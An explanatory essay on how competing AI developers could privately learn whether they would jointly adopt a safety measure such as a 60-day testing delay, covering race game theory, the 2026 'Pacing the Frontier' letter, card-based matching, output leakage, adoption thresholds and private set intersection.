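# How rival AI developers can find shared safety interests without revealing their positions

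## Why rival developers hide what they would agree to

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems sometimes want the same safety measure but don't adopt it. Each would adopt the measure if the others did, but each expects to lose something by being the first to say so. States can face the same problem. Cryptographers, mediators and diplomats have developed ways for rivals to learn whether they agree without telling one another what they would accept. Some use mathematical protocols to compare secret lists or calculate with secret numbers. Others rely on a neutral person, a language model running in sealed hardware, or quiet talks between officials.

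Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, are each about to finish a model much stronger than their last. The proposed measure is to hold each new model back for 60 days of outside testing before using it to help build the next one. Sixty days is a long time to wait while three rivals use their own new models to write code and run experiments, so A's managers would accept the delay, but only if B, C and D did too. This is conditional willingness, meaning readiness to adopt a measure provided that certain others adopt it too. A's position is what A would accept, including the least it would settle for. This may be very different from what A says in public. A match is the finding that the parties' positions on a given measure are compatible.

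If all four developers would delay as long as the others did, but none of them says so, they all go ahead even though each would have preferred the delay.

Conditional willingness is ordinary. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who will make room for a car crossing the lanes only if that car commits to moving along. A post on the forum LessWrong, *could frontier ai researchers collectively slow the race*, describes a version for individual researchers, who pledge to step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at all the leading labs pledge the same.

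### "We can't do this unless everyone does"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day. In the letter, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signers say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, endorsed the letter.

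Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' explanation for the appeal to Washington: a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the labs want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic had already proposed a joint mechanism in June for slowing or pausing the training of frontier models (the most capable ones) and warned that a pause by one lab would achieve much less. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an Anthropic engineer, wrote "We can't do this unless everyone does" in a comment beside his signature.

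The letter is good evidence that people inside the labs feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence of what any one company would accept if the others slowed down too. Signing it didn't commit anyone to anything. By a count that thezvi quotes, the signers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' staff, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

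### Two games that look alike

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reporting on the letter, described a situation in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer that slows alone risks defeat. This description fits a second game as well as it fits the prisoner's dilemma, and which game the developers are in determines whether finding a match is useful.

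An example with two developers, A and B, is enough to show why rivals hide what they would agree to. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the ranking of the payoffs matters much more than their exact values. The first table is an assurance game, in which each developer most prefers that both show restraint but fears being the only one to do so.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B goes ahead |
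|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs come from *Against racing to AGI*, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use them to set out a view they later reject.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the two tables is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. In both, joint restraint is better than a race, and holding back alone is the worst result.

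Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so A does better by holding back only if *p* is above two thirds. Two developers who both want the delay will therefore both go ahead if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of holding back. Once a match shows them that they both prefer joint restraint, each has good reason to raise its estimate.

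In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for going ahead. Going ahead is better at every probability, even if A is certain that B will hold back, so information about B cannot change A's best choice. A penalty of 1.5 points for going ahead could change it. The 4 would become 2.5 and the 2 would become 0.5, which would put the developers back in an assurance game, where a match is worth finding.

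Researchers disagree about which payoff table describes the AI race, mostly because they disagree about how much danger to assume. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, under its assumptions, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium (an outcome from which nobody gains by changing course alone), although everyone would be better off with coordinated restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two forces behind the racing. First, a lab bears only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, which is a quarter if there are four labs. Second, a head start lowers the other labs' odds of winning.

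*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the firms face something like the first table. The firms in the model care only about profit; if they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

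*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar map for states. One region, "Trust", is the assurance game. Another, "Preemption", includes the prisoner's dilemma and prevails when the two sides are nearly level, which is bad news for A to D if they are close to each other. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report on pausing AI that starts from a more hopeful premise. The report's working group considers a world whose leaders would rather pause than not, if they could be confident that the others were pausing too or that cheating would be detected in reasonable time. This is also the assurance game, but the group assumes it and does not try to show that today's leaders think that way.

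There may also be no match to find. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Over the whole game, the safe players can expect 59 each and the unsafe players 68 each, before accounting for the risk of disaster. The pair does better by developing safely only if that risk is above roughly 13%. If A to D privately believe that the danger is below a threshold of this kind, "no match" is the correct answer.

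A also does not know which of these games B thinks it is playing. A matching method is supposed to supply part of that information, but B has reasons to keep it private.

### What it costs to say so first

A's managers could just write to the other three. Suppose they do, and say that A will take the 60 days if everyone does.

B would have accepted the same terms, but it now has an incentive to hide that and ask for 90 days, or for a look at A's test results. If D trails A, it may do something worse and use A's letter to choose the best time to race. Roussel and colleagues describe this in another region of their map, "Subversion," in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it.

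Developers also have to consider how investors and employees would react. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%, so investors would pay attention if a lab said it was ready to delay a flagship model. Nobody knows how they would respond, which gives a finance department reason to advise silence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, later left the company and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A company that says it is willing to slow down gives its employees a standard to judge it by while it keeps going.

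Some of the signers evidently saw a personal risk as well. In an unofficial copy of the signature list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers (nearly a quarter) are anonymous, even though the letter did not yet ask any company to do anything.

A company that admits it would slow down under certain conditions can expect domestic opponents to accuse it both of surrendering and of being insincere. In the same Axios report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to talk of slowing down by saying "We can't pause", because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules, pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) complained that certain critics attribute any support for cooperative safety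 measures to hype or "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to bend the rules in their favour. He believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere.

Perhaps the worst case is that C reads A's letter and declines. C has revealed very little, while A has told three competitors what it would settle for and cannot take it back. They will remember it the next time the four negotiate over anything.

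### The case for saying it openly

Several signers of the July letter wanted to make their positions public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in the US, in China and at the labs could see that the others also want to slow down. They were trying to raise *p* in the first table above two thirds by speaking publicly.

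Google and OpenAI employees made the same argument in an earlier letter about military uses of AI. They accused government officials of trying to divide the companies and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

Openness also lets outsiders add pressure, whereas a secret match would give them nothing to support. A week after the July letter appeared, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once. The heads of several companies also spoke in favor of a slowdown that month.

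Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, would go further than a conditional promise and have a lab pause first, on its own terms, and resume if nobody follows. He doubts that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company, because it obliges managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, and companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a fair objection to every method of matching, because a match has to be clear enough for a board to act on it.

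Secrecy can also hide collusion. Dafoe and colleagues warned that people can use skill at cooperating to exclude outsiders. If four dominant companies agree in private on when to deploy new models, they look a lot like a cartel, and their customers and smaller competitors are not there to object.

These are serious arguments, but openness about capabilities is different from openness about positions, and may matter more. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Developer A could let inspectors see what it has built without revealing the shortest delay it would accept.

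Public statements also tend to be vague. The letter was a compromise, which thezvi admired for saying about as much as it could without losing signers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out how much the signers' own comments differed: Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good. Even after these public statements, nobody outside A could say whether A would hold a model back for 60 days if B, C and D did, which is the kind of question confidential methods are meant to answer.

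### An ideal go-between

If all four developers completely trusted one person, each could tell her its true position in private. She would announce "match" or "no match" to everyone at once, depending on whether all four would accept the 60-day delay if all four adopted it, and keep everything else secret. If only C refused, A would hear "no match" but could not tell who refused. C would learn nothing about the others, because its own refusal guaranteed that result.

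Cryptographers judge a protocol's privacy by comparing it with an imagined trusted third party. The protocol is as private as it can be if the people who run it learn no more than the third party would have told them. A real person or organization can fill this role. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for frontier developers, the developers share a single auditor. But a real auditor can disclose what she learns, get hacked or receive a subpoena, and she may have her own views about which developer should win.

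Even the ideal one has limits. She cannot tell whether C wrote down its true position, and she cannot make A wait out the 60 days. Five questions therefore apply to any method that tries to replace her:

1. What leaks? The procedure may expose a party's position while it runs, and the result alone may give something away.
2. Does lying pay? A developer might, for instance, enter a false yes just to learn another's answer, which is called probing.
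3. Whom must the parties trust? It could be a mediator, a chip manufacturer, the author of some software, or one another.
4. Does the result bind anyone? In a prisoner's dilemma, a match without a penalty behind it is worth very little.
5. Is the exchange lawful? Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other and agree on, whatever their motives.

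## What a yes-or-no match reveals

A developer's position can be written as 1 if it would accept the 60-day delay provided all four adopted it, and as 0 if it would not. The ideal go-between's announcement then depends only on whether all four numbers are 1, a function logicians call AND. Two people can compute AND with five playing cards and no go-between.

### The five-card trick

The method comes from Bert den Boer (1990), in *More Efficient Match-Making and Satisfiability*, who had presented it at a conference the year before. His example is two strangers who would like to know whether they share an interest, but who both keep quiet for fear of an embarrassing "no". Managers from A and B could use it to compare their answers about the delay:

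1. Take two identical hearts and three identical spades, all with the same back. Three different spades from one deck would give the order away, so use several decks or draw the suits on slips of paper.
2. Give A and B one heart and one spade each, and lay the last spade face down between them.
3. A lays its two cards face down to the left of that spade, and B lays its two to the right. To say yes, put the heart on the outside, at the end of the row. To say no, put it on the inside.
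4. Gather the row into a pile without changing the order. Take turns cutting the pile, which means moving some cards from the top to the bottom, until neither side can know how far the order has shifted.
5. Turn the cards up in a circle. If the two hearts are neighbors, both sides said yes.

These are the four possible rows before the cut:

| A's answer | B's answer | Cards, left to right | The hearts, once in a circle |
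|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | ♥ ♠ ♠ ♠ ♥ | Neighbors |
| Yes | No | ♥ ♠ ♠ ♥ ♠ | One spade between them |
| No | Yes | ♠ ♥ ♠ ♠ ♥ | One spade between them |
| No | No | ♠ ♥ ♠ ♥ ♠ | One spade between them |

Cutting the pile only rotates the circle, so it cannot separate neighboring hearts or bring separated ones together. But it hides who said no. Suppose the cards come up as ♥ ♠ ♥ ♠ ♠. If only A said yes, the row reaches this order after a shift of three cards. If only B said yes, it takes a shift of four, and if both said no, a shift of one. As long as every shift from zero to four is equally likely, nobody can tell from the cards which of these happened.

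People asked to cut a deck tend to move at least one card, although leaving the deck alone should be as likely as any other choice. Kim and Cetinkaya (2025), in *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles*, calculated what this habit reveals. Suppose B has said no, A makes the only cut, and A never leaves the deck alone. If the cards come up as ♥ ♠ ♠ ♥ ♠, B knows they did not start in that order, so A must also have said no. By their formula, B learns A's answer for certain in one game out of four. If A cuts a second time, B's best guess in the revealing cases is right only 57% of the time, and after a third cut 52%, which is close to chance.

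Four developers need more cards. According to *Balance-Based Cryptography* (2025), which reviews earlier work of this kind, 2*n* + 2 cards are enough for *n* players to compute any yes-or-no function that depends only on how many of them said yes. Ten cards are therefore enough for A to D. Cryptographers have also built such protocols from coins, envelopes and PEZ candy dispensers. Companies that don't want to meet in person can compute the same functions over a network with secure multiparty computation.

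### The leak that cryptography cannot remove

Even with perfect cutting, A and B may learn different amounts. If A said no, it learns nothing about B, just as C learned nothing from the go-between when it refused. If A said yes, the result is the same as B's answer. So if A said yes and B said no, A finds out that B refused, but B cannot tell whether A was willing.

For rivals this is a fairly good bargain, because nobody learns of a yes unless everyone said yes. Refusals get less protection.

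Output leakage is what a party can infer about the others from the result alone. The UN's handbook on private computation (2023) treats it as a separate problem from keeping the inputs secret during the calculation. Better cryptography solves only the problem of keeping the inputs secret. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) points out that the standard definition of security allows a participant to learn the result and anything it can deduce from the result and its own input. For example, two people who securely compute their average salary can each work out the other's salary exactly. An honest mediator or a sealed machine used in place of the protocol would have the same leak, as *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes.

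A larger group gives each refuser somewhere to hide. Suppose A is willing, and believes that B, C and D are each willing with probability 0.7, independently of one another. The chance that all three are willing is 0.7³, or 0.343. After hearing "no match", A should revise its estimate for B to

(0.7 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) ≈ 0.54.

In 1,000 such situations, B is willing in 700. In 343 of those, C and D are willing too, and A hears "match". B is willing in 357 of the 657 situations with no match, so hearing "no match" lowers A's estimate that B is willing from 70% to 54%. The same is true for C and D.

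The same calculation for other group sizes shows what the extra cover costs:

| Developers, including A | Chance of a match if A is willing | A's estimate for B after "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.69 |

With ten developers, "no match" says almost nothing about B, but it is also what A will nearly always hear.

The figure of 0.54 assumes that A starts with the same estimate for all three rivals. If A instead starts at 0.95 for B and C and 0.3 for D, "no match" lowers its estimate to 0.93 for B and C, and to 0.04 for D. The group does very little to hide the answer of a developer that everyone already suspects. The answers are also unlikely to be independent, because all four developers read the same research on the dangers and watch the same competitors.

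Developers can also tell each other how they answered. If A and B learn that they both said yes, they know that C or D refused, and their estimate for each of those two falls to 0.41, the figure for a group of three. If C then tells them that it also said yes, all three know that D refused.

The developers could reduce the leak by deliberately falsifying some results. Baccarini and colleagues mention earlier research on distorting outputs for this purpose. Suppose A and B agree to report one real match in ten, chosen at random, as "no match". If A is willing and gets "no match", it should now put the chance that B was willing at 19% instead of zero. But with four developers, the same rule raises A's estimate only from 54% to 57%, which seems too small a gain to justify losing a tenth of all agreements.

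### Asking again with smaller groups

After a "no match" among four developers, the obvious next step is to rerun the protocol without one of them. If A, B and C get a match, all three know that D was the one that refused, and D had no chance to object to the second run. A could identify who refused even faster by running the two-party version with each rival in turn, because a willing party always learns the other's answer.

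Sums and averages have the same weakness. If an employer publishes its total payroll the day before one person leaves and again the day after, anyone can find that person's salary by subtraction. Baccarini and colleagues studied repeated salary calculations and found that participants keep the most privacy when half of the group changes between runs. Four developers looking for a coalition would naturally remove one member at a time, which gives them less privacy.

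The group of developers is also small. The organizers of a Boston pay study, which used secure computation to compare men's and women's salaries, were advised to include at least five contributors. A group of four developers would not meet that minimum.

AND also gives an unwilling developer a reason to lie, because a party learns something about the others only if it enters yes. Averages do not have this problem. A participant in a salary average can subtract its own contribution and learn the same amount about the others whatever salary it enters.

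Four developers can form eleven groups of two or more. Asking about the groups one by one reveals each group that fails, although the developers only need to know the largest group that works. It is better to ask each developer one more detailed question and then announce a single result.

### Adoption thresholds

A developer's adoption threshold is the smallest number of adopters, including itself, at which it is willing to adopt. A threshold of 1 means it will adopt even if no other developer does. With four developers, a threshold of 5 means it will never adopt, because there can't be five adopters.

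*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) gives the rule for combining these answers. The rule takes the largest number *k* such that at least *k* parties have thresholds of *k* or less, and those parties adopt.

Suppose the thresholds are 2 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 5 for D. For *k* = 4, only three developers have thresholds of 4 or less, so a group of four fails. For *k* = 3, the same three developers qualify, which is enough, so A, B and C adopt the delay. Under the AND rule, D's refusal would have made the result "no" for everyone.

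Crossing out names gives the same answer. The procedure starts with all four developers and removes any whose threshold is above the size of the group. This removes D and leaves three. A, B and C all accept a group of three, so the process stops. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) uses this procedure for employees who will sign a controversial letter only if enough colleagues sign too. He proves that it finds a unique largest group, as long as an additional member never makes the existing members worse off.

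That assumption could fail for developers. A might be willing to delay alongside B, but not if C joined and gained access to the shared test results. There could then be two acceptable groups, {A, B} and {B, C}, that cannot be merged, and someone would have to choose between them.

One additional participant can change the result. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that keeps accusations against the same person confidential until enough accusers have come forward. Each accuser chooses how many are enough. Suppose three people file with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The system excludes the person who chose 5, because there are only three accusers. That leaves too few for the person who chose 3, and then the person who chose 2 is alone, so nobody's name is revealed. If a fourth person files with a threshold of 3, the system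 excludes only the person who chose 5 and releases the other three accusations together.

Public announcements often cannot reach the same group. Dafoe and colleagues, in their survey of cooperative AI, describe how American states openly pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. But this works only if publishing such a pledge carries little risk. If developers would announce only when enough others had already done so, A, B and C would all stay silent, because none of them has a threshold of 1. Cashman gives an example with one person who has already spoken out and four supporters who need totals of 2, 3, 5 and 5. The first two supporters join in turn, bringing the total to three, but the last two stay out because each would be only the fourth name. If someone collects both of their signatures privately and publishes them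 together, the total reaches five and everyone's threshold is met.

Thresholds have some experimental support. In one of Reischmann's examples, five people can each keep one unit of money or put it into a project that pays everybody 0.4 units for each unit contributed. A lone contributor loses 0.6, but if three people contribute, each receives 1.2, more than the 1 they would have had if nobody contributed. A sensible person could therefore offer to contribute if at least three people do in total. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested offers of this form in a laboratory and found significantly higher contribution rates than when people chose whether to give.

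This game is a form of prisoner's dilemma, so a match by itself should not help. It helped in the laboratory because the rule also determined who contributed, so nobody could find a match and then keep the money. A to D would need some other way to make the result binding. Even with binding offers, "never" from all five people is an equilibrium in Reischmann's model, because no one can gain by changing only their own offer.

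A count of adopters also omits who they are. By entering 2, A agrees to delay with any one rival, even if the two strongest competitors keep going. A may want to delay only if D does, but it cannot express that with a single number. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) extends conditional commitments to amounts, so that each country states how much it will do for every combination of efforts by the others. A developer could likewise offer to wait 60 days if the others wait 60, and 30 if they wait 30.

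### What to announce

If the announcement is "A, B and C", everyone who hears it can work out D's threshold exactly. If D had entered 4 or less, the group would have included all four developers. D must therefore have entered 5, so the other three know that it would have refused even if everyone else had agreed.

A, B and C reveal much less about themselves. Each must have a threshold of 3 or less, but nobody can tell whether A would have settled for two adopters or gone ahead alone. Two developers left out together also keep some privacy. If the announcement were "A and B", listeners could infer that neither C nor D would adopt as one of only three, and that at least one of them said never, but they couldn't tell which.

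With four developers, announcing only the number of adopters is a bad idea, because a developer that refused can learn more than those that agreed. Suppose the announced number is three and D is the one that refused. D then knows that A, B and C are all willing, while A knows only that two of its three rivals are willing, not which two. D is also the developer that might use the other three's delay to overtake them.

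| Announcement | Use to A, B and C | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| A bare yes: "some group of at least two works" | Very little, since they don't know who is in it | D learns that at least two of its rivals are willing |
| A count: "three" | Slightly more, but still no names | D learns that all three rivals are willing |
| Named members: "A, B and C" | They can start making arrangements | Every listener learns that D said never |
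| Shared measures: "the delay and incident reports" | They can start drafting terms, if they fixed the membership beforehand | A learns that someone refused each measure on its own list that is missing from the result |

A yes alone works well for the original AND question, which names all four members in advance. Counts suit large groups better. If 500 employees sign a letter in confidence, publishing the number may influence their managers without exposing anyone. But Cashman observes that a count doesn't tell supporters whom they can coordinate with. Three developers that intend to hold back their models for 60 days need to know who the others are, if only to check that they are waiting too.

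For A to D, the best choice is probably to send the members' names only to the members. D would be told that it is not in a group, which it already knew. This does not hide D's refusal from A, B and C, and D may notice the delay once it starts, but D would not receive a list of rivals that are about to slow down.

The developers also need to decide what happens if no group forms. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, distinguishes "failure privacy", which keeps names secret after a failed attempt, from "attempt privacy", which also hides the attempt itself from outsiders. Attempt privacy is worth having here. If the press reported that four developers had secretly tried to agree on a delay and failed, investors and officials would know that at least one had refused, and each company would have to say whether it had.

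Announcing shared measures lets the developers ask about several proposals at once. For two developers, A and B, each measure works like a separate five-card trick. A learns B's answer on every measure A accepts and nothing about B's answers on the rest.

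## Private set intersection: comparing lists of acceptable measures

To compare dozens of measures, A and B would have to repeat the card trick dozens of times. Private set intersection (PSI) can compare them all in a single exchange. Each party enters a list, and one or both learn which items the lists share but nothing about the other items. A's list would contain every measure it would adopt if B did too.

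The idea is about 40 years old. *A More Efficient Cryptographic Matchmaking Protocol* (Meadows, 1986) described how two users who distrust each other could check whether they held matching credentials, and reveal them only if they did. A trusted third party had to sign the users up but did not have to be present when they compared credentials. In 1999, Huberman, Franklin and Hogg published a protocol for comparing whole lists. *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* (Rosulek and Trieu, 2021) calls it the first and arguably the simplest protocol for PSI. *Efficient Private Matching and Set Intersection* (Freedman, Nissim and Pinkas, 2004) used different mathematics and presented several variants, including one for more than two parties.

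### Why exchanging hashes is not enough

A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the text from the hash. So A and B might consider hashing every item on their lists and exchanging the results. Shared measures would show up as identical hashes, and the rest would look meaningless.

But hashing doesn't protect items that are easy to guess, such as safety measures. If there are only 40 plausible measures, B can hash all 40 in a fraction of a second and look for the results on A's list, without reversing any hashes. B then knows everything A would accept, and A has no way of finding out that B looked. Mixing a shared password into the hashes doesn't help, because B would know the password.

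### Two secret exponents

The 1999 protocol fixes this by giving each party a secret number that the other never learns. It borrows from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* describes as a way for two parties to agree on a secret key without an eavesdropper discovering it. All the arithmetic is "modulo" some number, which means dividing by that number and keeping only the remainder. For example, 4³ modulo 23 is 18, because dividing 64 by 23 leaves a remainder of 18.

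1. A and B use the same public hash function to turn each measure into a number. Suppose the 60-day delay becomes 4. A would also accept incident reports, which become 12, and B would also accept sharing test results, which becomes 13.
2. A picks the secret exponent 3, and B picks 7.
3. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends B the results, 18 and 3. B raises its own to the power of 7 and sends A 8 and 9.
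4. Each side raises the numbers it received to its own secret exponent and returns them in the same order.
5. Both sides look for numbers that appear on both of the resulting lists.

| Measure | Whose list | Hash | After one exponent | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day delay | A | 4 | 18 | **6** |
| 60-day delay | B | 4 | 8 | **6** |
| Incident reports | A | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Sharing test results | B | 13 | 9 | 16 |

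The delay ends up as 6 on both lists because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, so (4³)⁷ and (4⁷)³ both equal 4²¹. A knows its own 6 came from the delay, so it has found the match. It also sees a 16 but can't tell which measure that is. To check whether 16 stands for sharing test results, A would have to raise 13 to both exponents, and it doesn't know B's exponent.

A can still count B's numbers and see that B accepts two measures. To hide this, both sides can pad their lists with random numbers to an agreed length. They should also shuffle their lists before sending them, in case the order reveals something.

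With a modulus as small as 23, however, B can work out A's secret exponent. B knows that A's 18 was the delay, because it turned into 6. The delay's hash is 4, so B tries 4¹, which is 4, then 4², which is 16, then 4³, which is 18, and concludes that A's exponent is 3. B then cubes the hashes of other plausible measures until it finds that 12, the hash of incident reports, gives 3, the other number A sent. B now knows that A would accept incident reports.

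Finding an exponent in this way is the discrete logarithm problem. *Matching Secrets in the Absence of a Continuously Available Trusted Authority* (Meadows and Mutchler, 1987) bases a matching protocol on the difficulty of this problem. The problem is only hard when there are too many exponents to try them all. Rosulek and Trieu use a group called Curve25519, whose elements are points on a curve with coordinates modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, a number with 77 digits. No known method could find the exponent in this group on today's computers.

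### A list of everything

With PSI, A can test a guess about B's list only by entering the guessed measure while B is taking part. But A can probe every measure at once by entering all 40, and the overlap is then B's entire list. Rosulek and Trieu write that PSI provides "no security whatsoever" in that case.

Protocols that withstand cheating do not solve this problem. Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but study everything they see, from malicious parties, who may depart from it in any way. Freedman and colleagues give an example of what a malicious party can do. In their protocol, A hides its list in a polynomial *P* that equals zero at every item on the list and nowhere else. A encrypts the coefficients in a way that lets B calculate with them but not read them. For each of its own items *y*, B picks a random number *r* and returns an encryption of

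*r* · *P*(*y*) + *y*.

If *y* is on A's list, the first term is zero and A decrypts *y*. Otherwise A gets a random number. But a malicious B could return *r* · (*P*(*y*) + *P*(*y′*)) + *y″* instead. A would then believe that *y″* was a match whenever its own list contained both *y* and *y′*, even if B would never accept *y″*.

Freedman and colleagues block this trick with a version that lets A redo B's calculation and reject it if it is wrong. They add that no protocol can stop a party from refusing to take part, entering a false list or quitting early. If one side sees the result first, it can quit before the other learns anything. Many of the fastest protocols give the result to only one side.

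### Making probing harder

One remedy is to cap the length of the lists. If the menu has 40 measures and nobody may enter more than ten, A can probe only a quarter of it in one run. But protocols enforce such caps rather loosely. For a cap of 1,024 items, Rosulek and Trieu's proof guarantees only that the party receiving the result cannot enter more than about eight times as many. By the same formula, and against an equally powerful attacker, a cap of ten rules out only lists of 70 or more, so it guarantees nothing for a menu of 40. Rosulek and Trieu suspect that nobody could find such an oversized input in practice, but they have not proved it.

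Repeated runs are a more practical worry, because A can cover the menu in four runs by entering ten different measures each time. The parties can prevent this by each committing to one encrypted list and using it in every run. Caps also hurt honest developers, because one that would accept 15 measures has to leave out five and may miss a match.

An authority could also certify the inputs by signing every item that a party is entitled to enter. This works well for facts. *Sharing information with competitors* (Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang, 2018) studies rivals who each want to learn as much as possible while the others learn as little as possible. Many of its results assume that a player must enter its true information or stay out, which the paper considers realistic if a trusted authority has signed the inputs. But no authority has a record of what A is willing to do. Even if an auditor certified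 that A's board had voted for the delay, the board could have voted for all 40 measures just to find out which ones B would accept.

The auditor would also learn A's position, which brings back the risks of a real go-between. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem" in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Newer protocols reduce the problem by letting the auditor certify a list without seeing all of it.

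The parties can also agree to learn less. Freedman and colleagues describe one variant that reveals only the number of shared items and another that reveals only whether this number exceeds a threshold. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, by Miao, Patel and colleagues, gives a version that reveals the number and the sum of values attached to the shared items, and withstands cheating by either side. If only the number is revealed and A enters all 40 measures, it learns how many B accepts but not which ones. A can still test a single measure, such as the 60-day delay, by entering it and filling the rest of its list with nonsense. An answer of 1 then means B would accept the delay.

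The number of shared measures is probably most useful as a first step. Knowing that they share five measures gives A and B a good reason to start talks, although they cannot act on it until they know which five. *Finding One Common Item Privately* (Beauregard, Xia and Rosulek, 2022) covers the case where parties want to find just one shared item, which might suit developers who need a starting point.

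These remedies limit what A can learn by submitting a false list, but A still loses nothing by submitting one unless listing a measure as acceptable commits it to something.

### What it costs

The computing resources required are negligible. For lists of 128 items, Rosulek and Trieu's protocol sends about 8 kilobytes and takes 62 milliseconds on a fast network, or 222 milliseconds on a slower one. It protects against malicious parties and is still slightly faster than the 1999 protocol, which protects only against semi-honest ones. According to Rosulek and Trieu, Google has deployed a system similar to PSI for calculations with other businesses, and chose the Diffie–Hellman approach because it sends little data.

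Researchers keep making PSI faster. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-party protocol that uses fast hashing and bitwise operations for nearly all of its work. But with a few dozen measures, A and B would hardly notice the difference, and they have good reason to prefer a protocol that other cryptographers have tried to break for some years. *Polynomial Representation Is Tricky* (Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias, 2021) describes serious attacks on three PSI protocols that Ghosh and Nilges had published two years earlier with proofs of security against active cheating.

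### Four lists

If A ran two-party PSI with B, C and D in turn, it would again learn which rival refused a measure. Multi-party PSI reveals only the measures that appear on all four lists.

Freedman and colleagues sketch how this can work, starting with a version that fails. One party, the leader, splits each of its items into random pieces, one for each of the others. A party can recover its correct piece only if the item is on its own list. Everyone publishes what they recovered, and if the pieces combine to give the item, it is on every list. But the leader knows the correct pieces, so it can see who has the item. In the corrected version, the other parties also add random numbers that cancel out when all the contributions are combined. The leader then sees whether all of them have the item, but can't read any single contribution.

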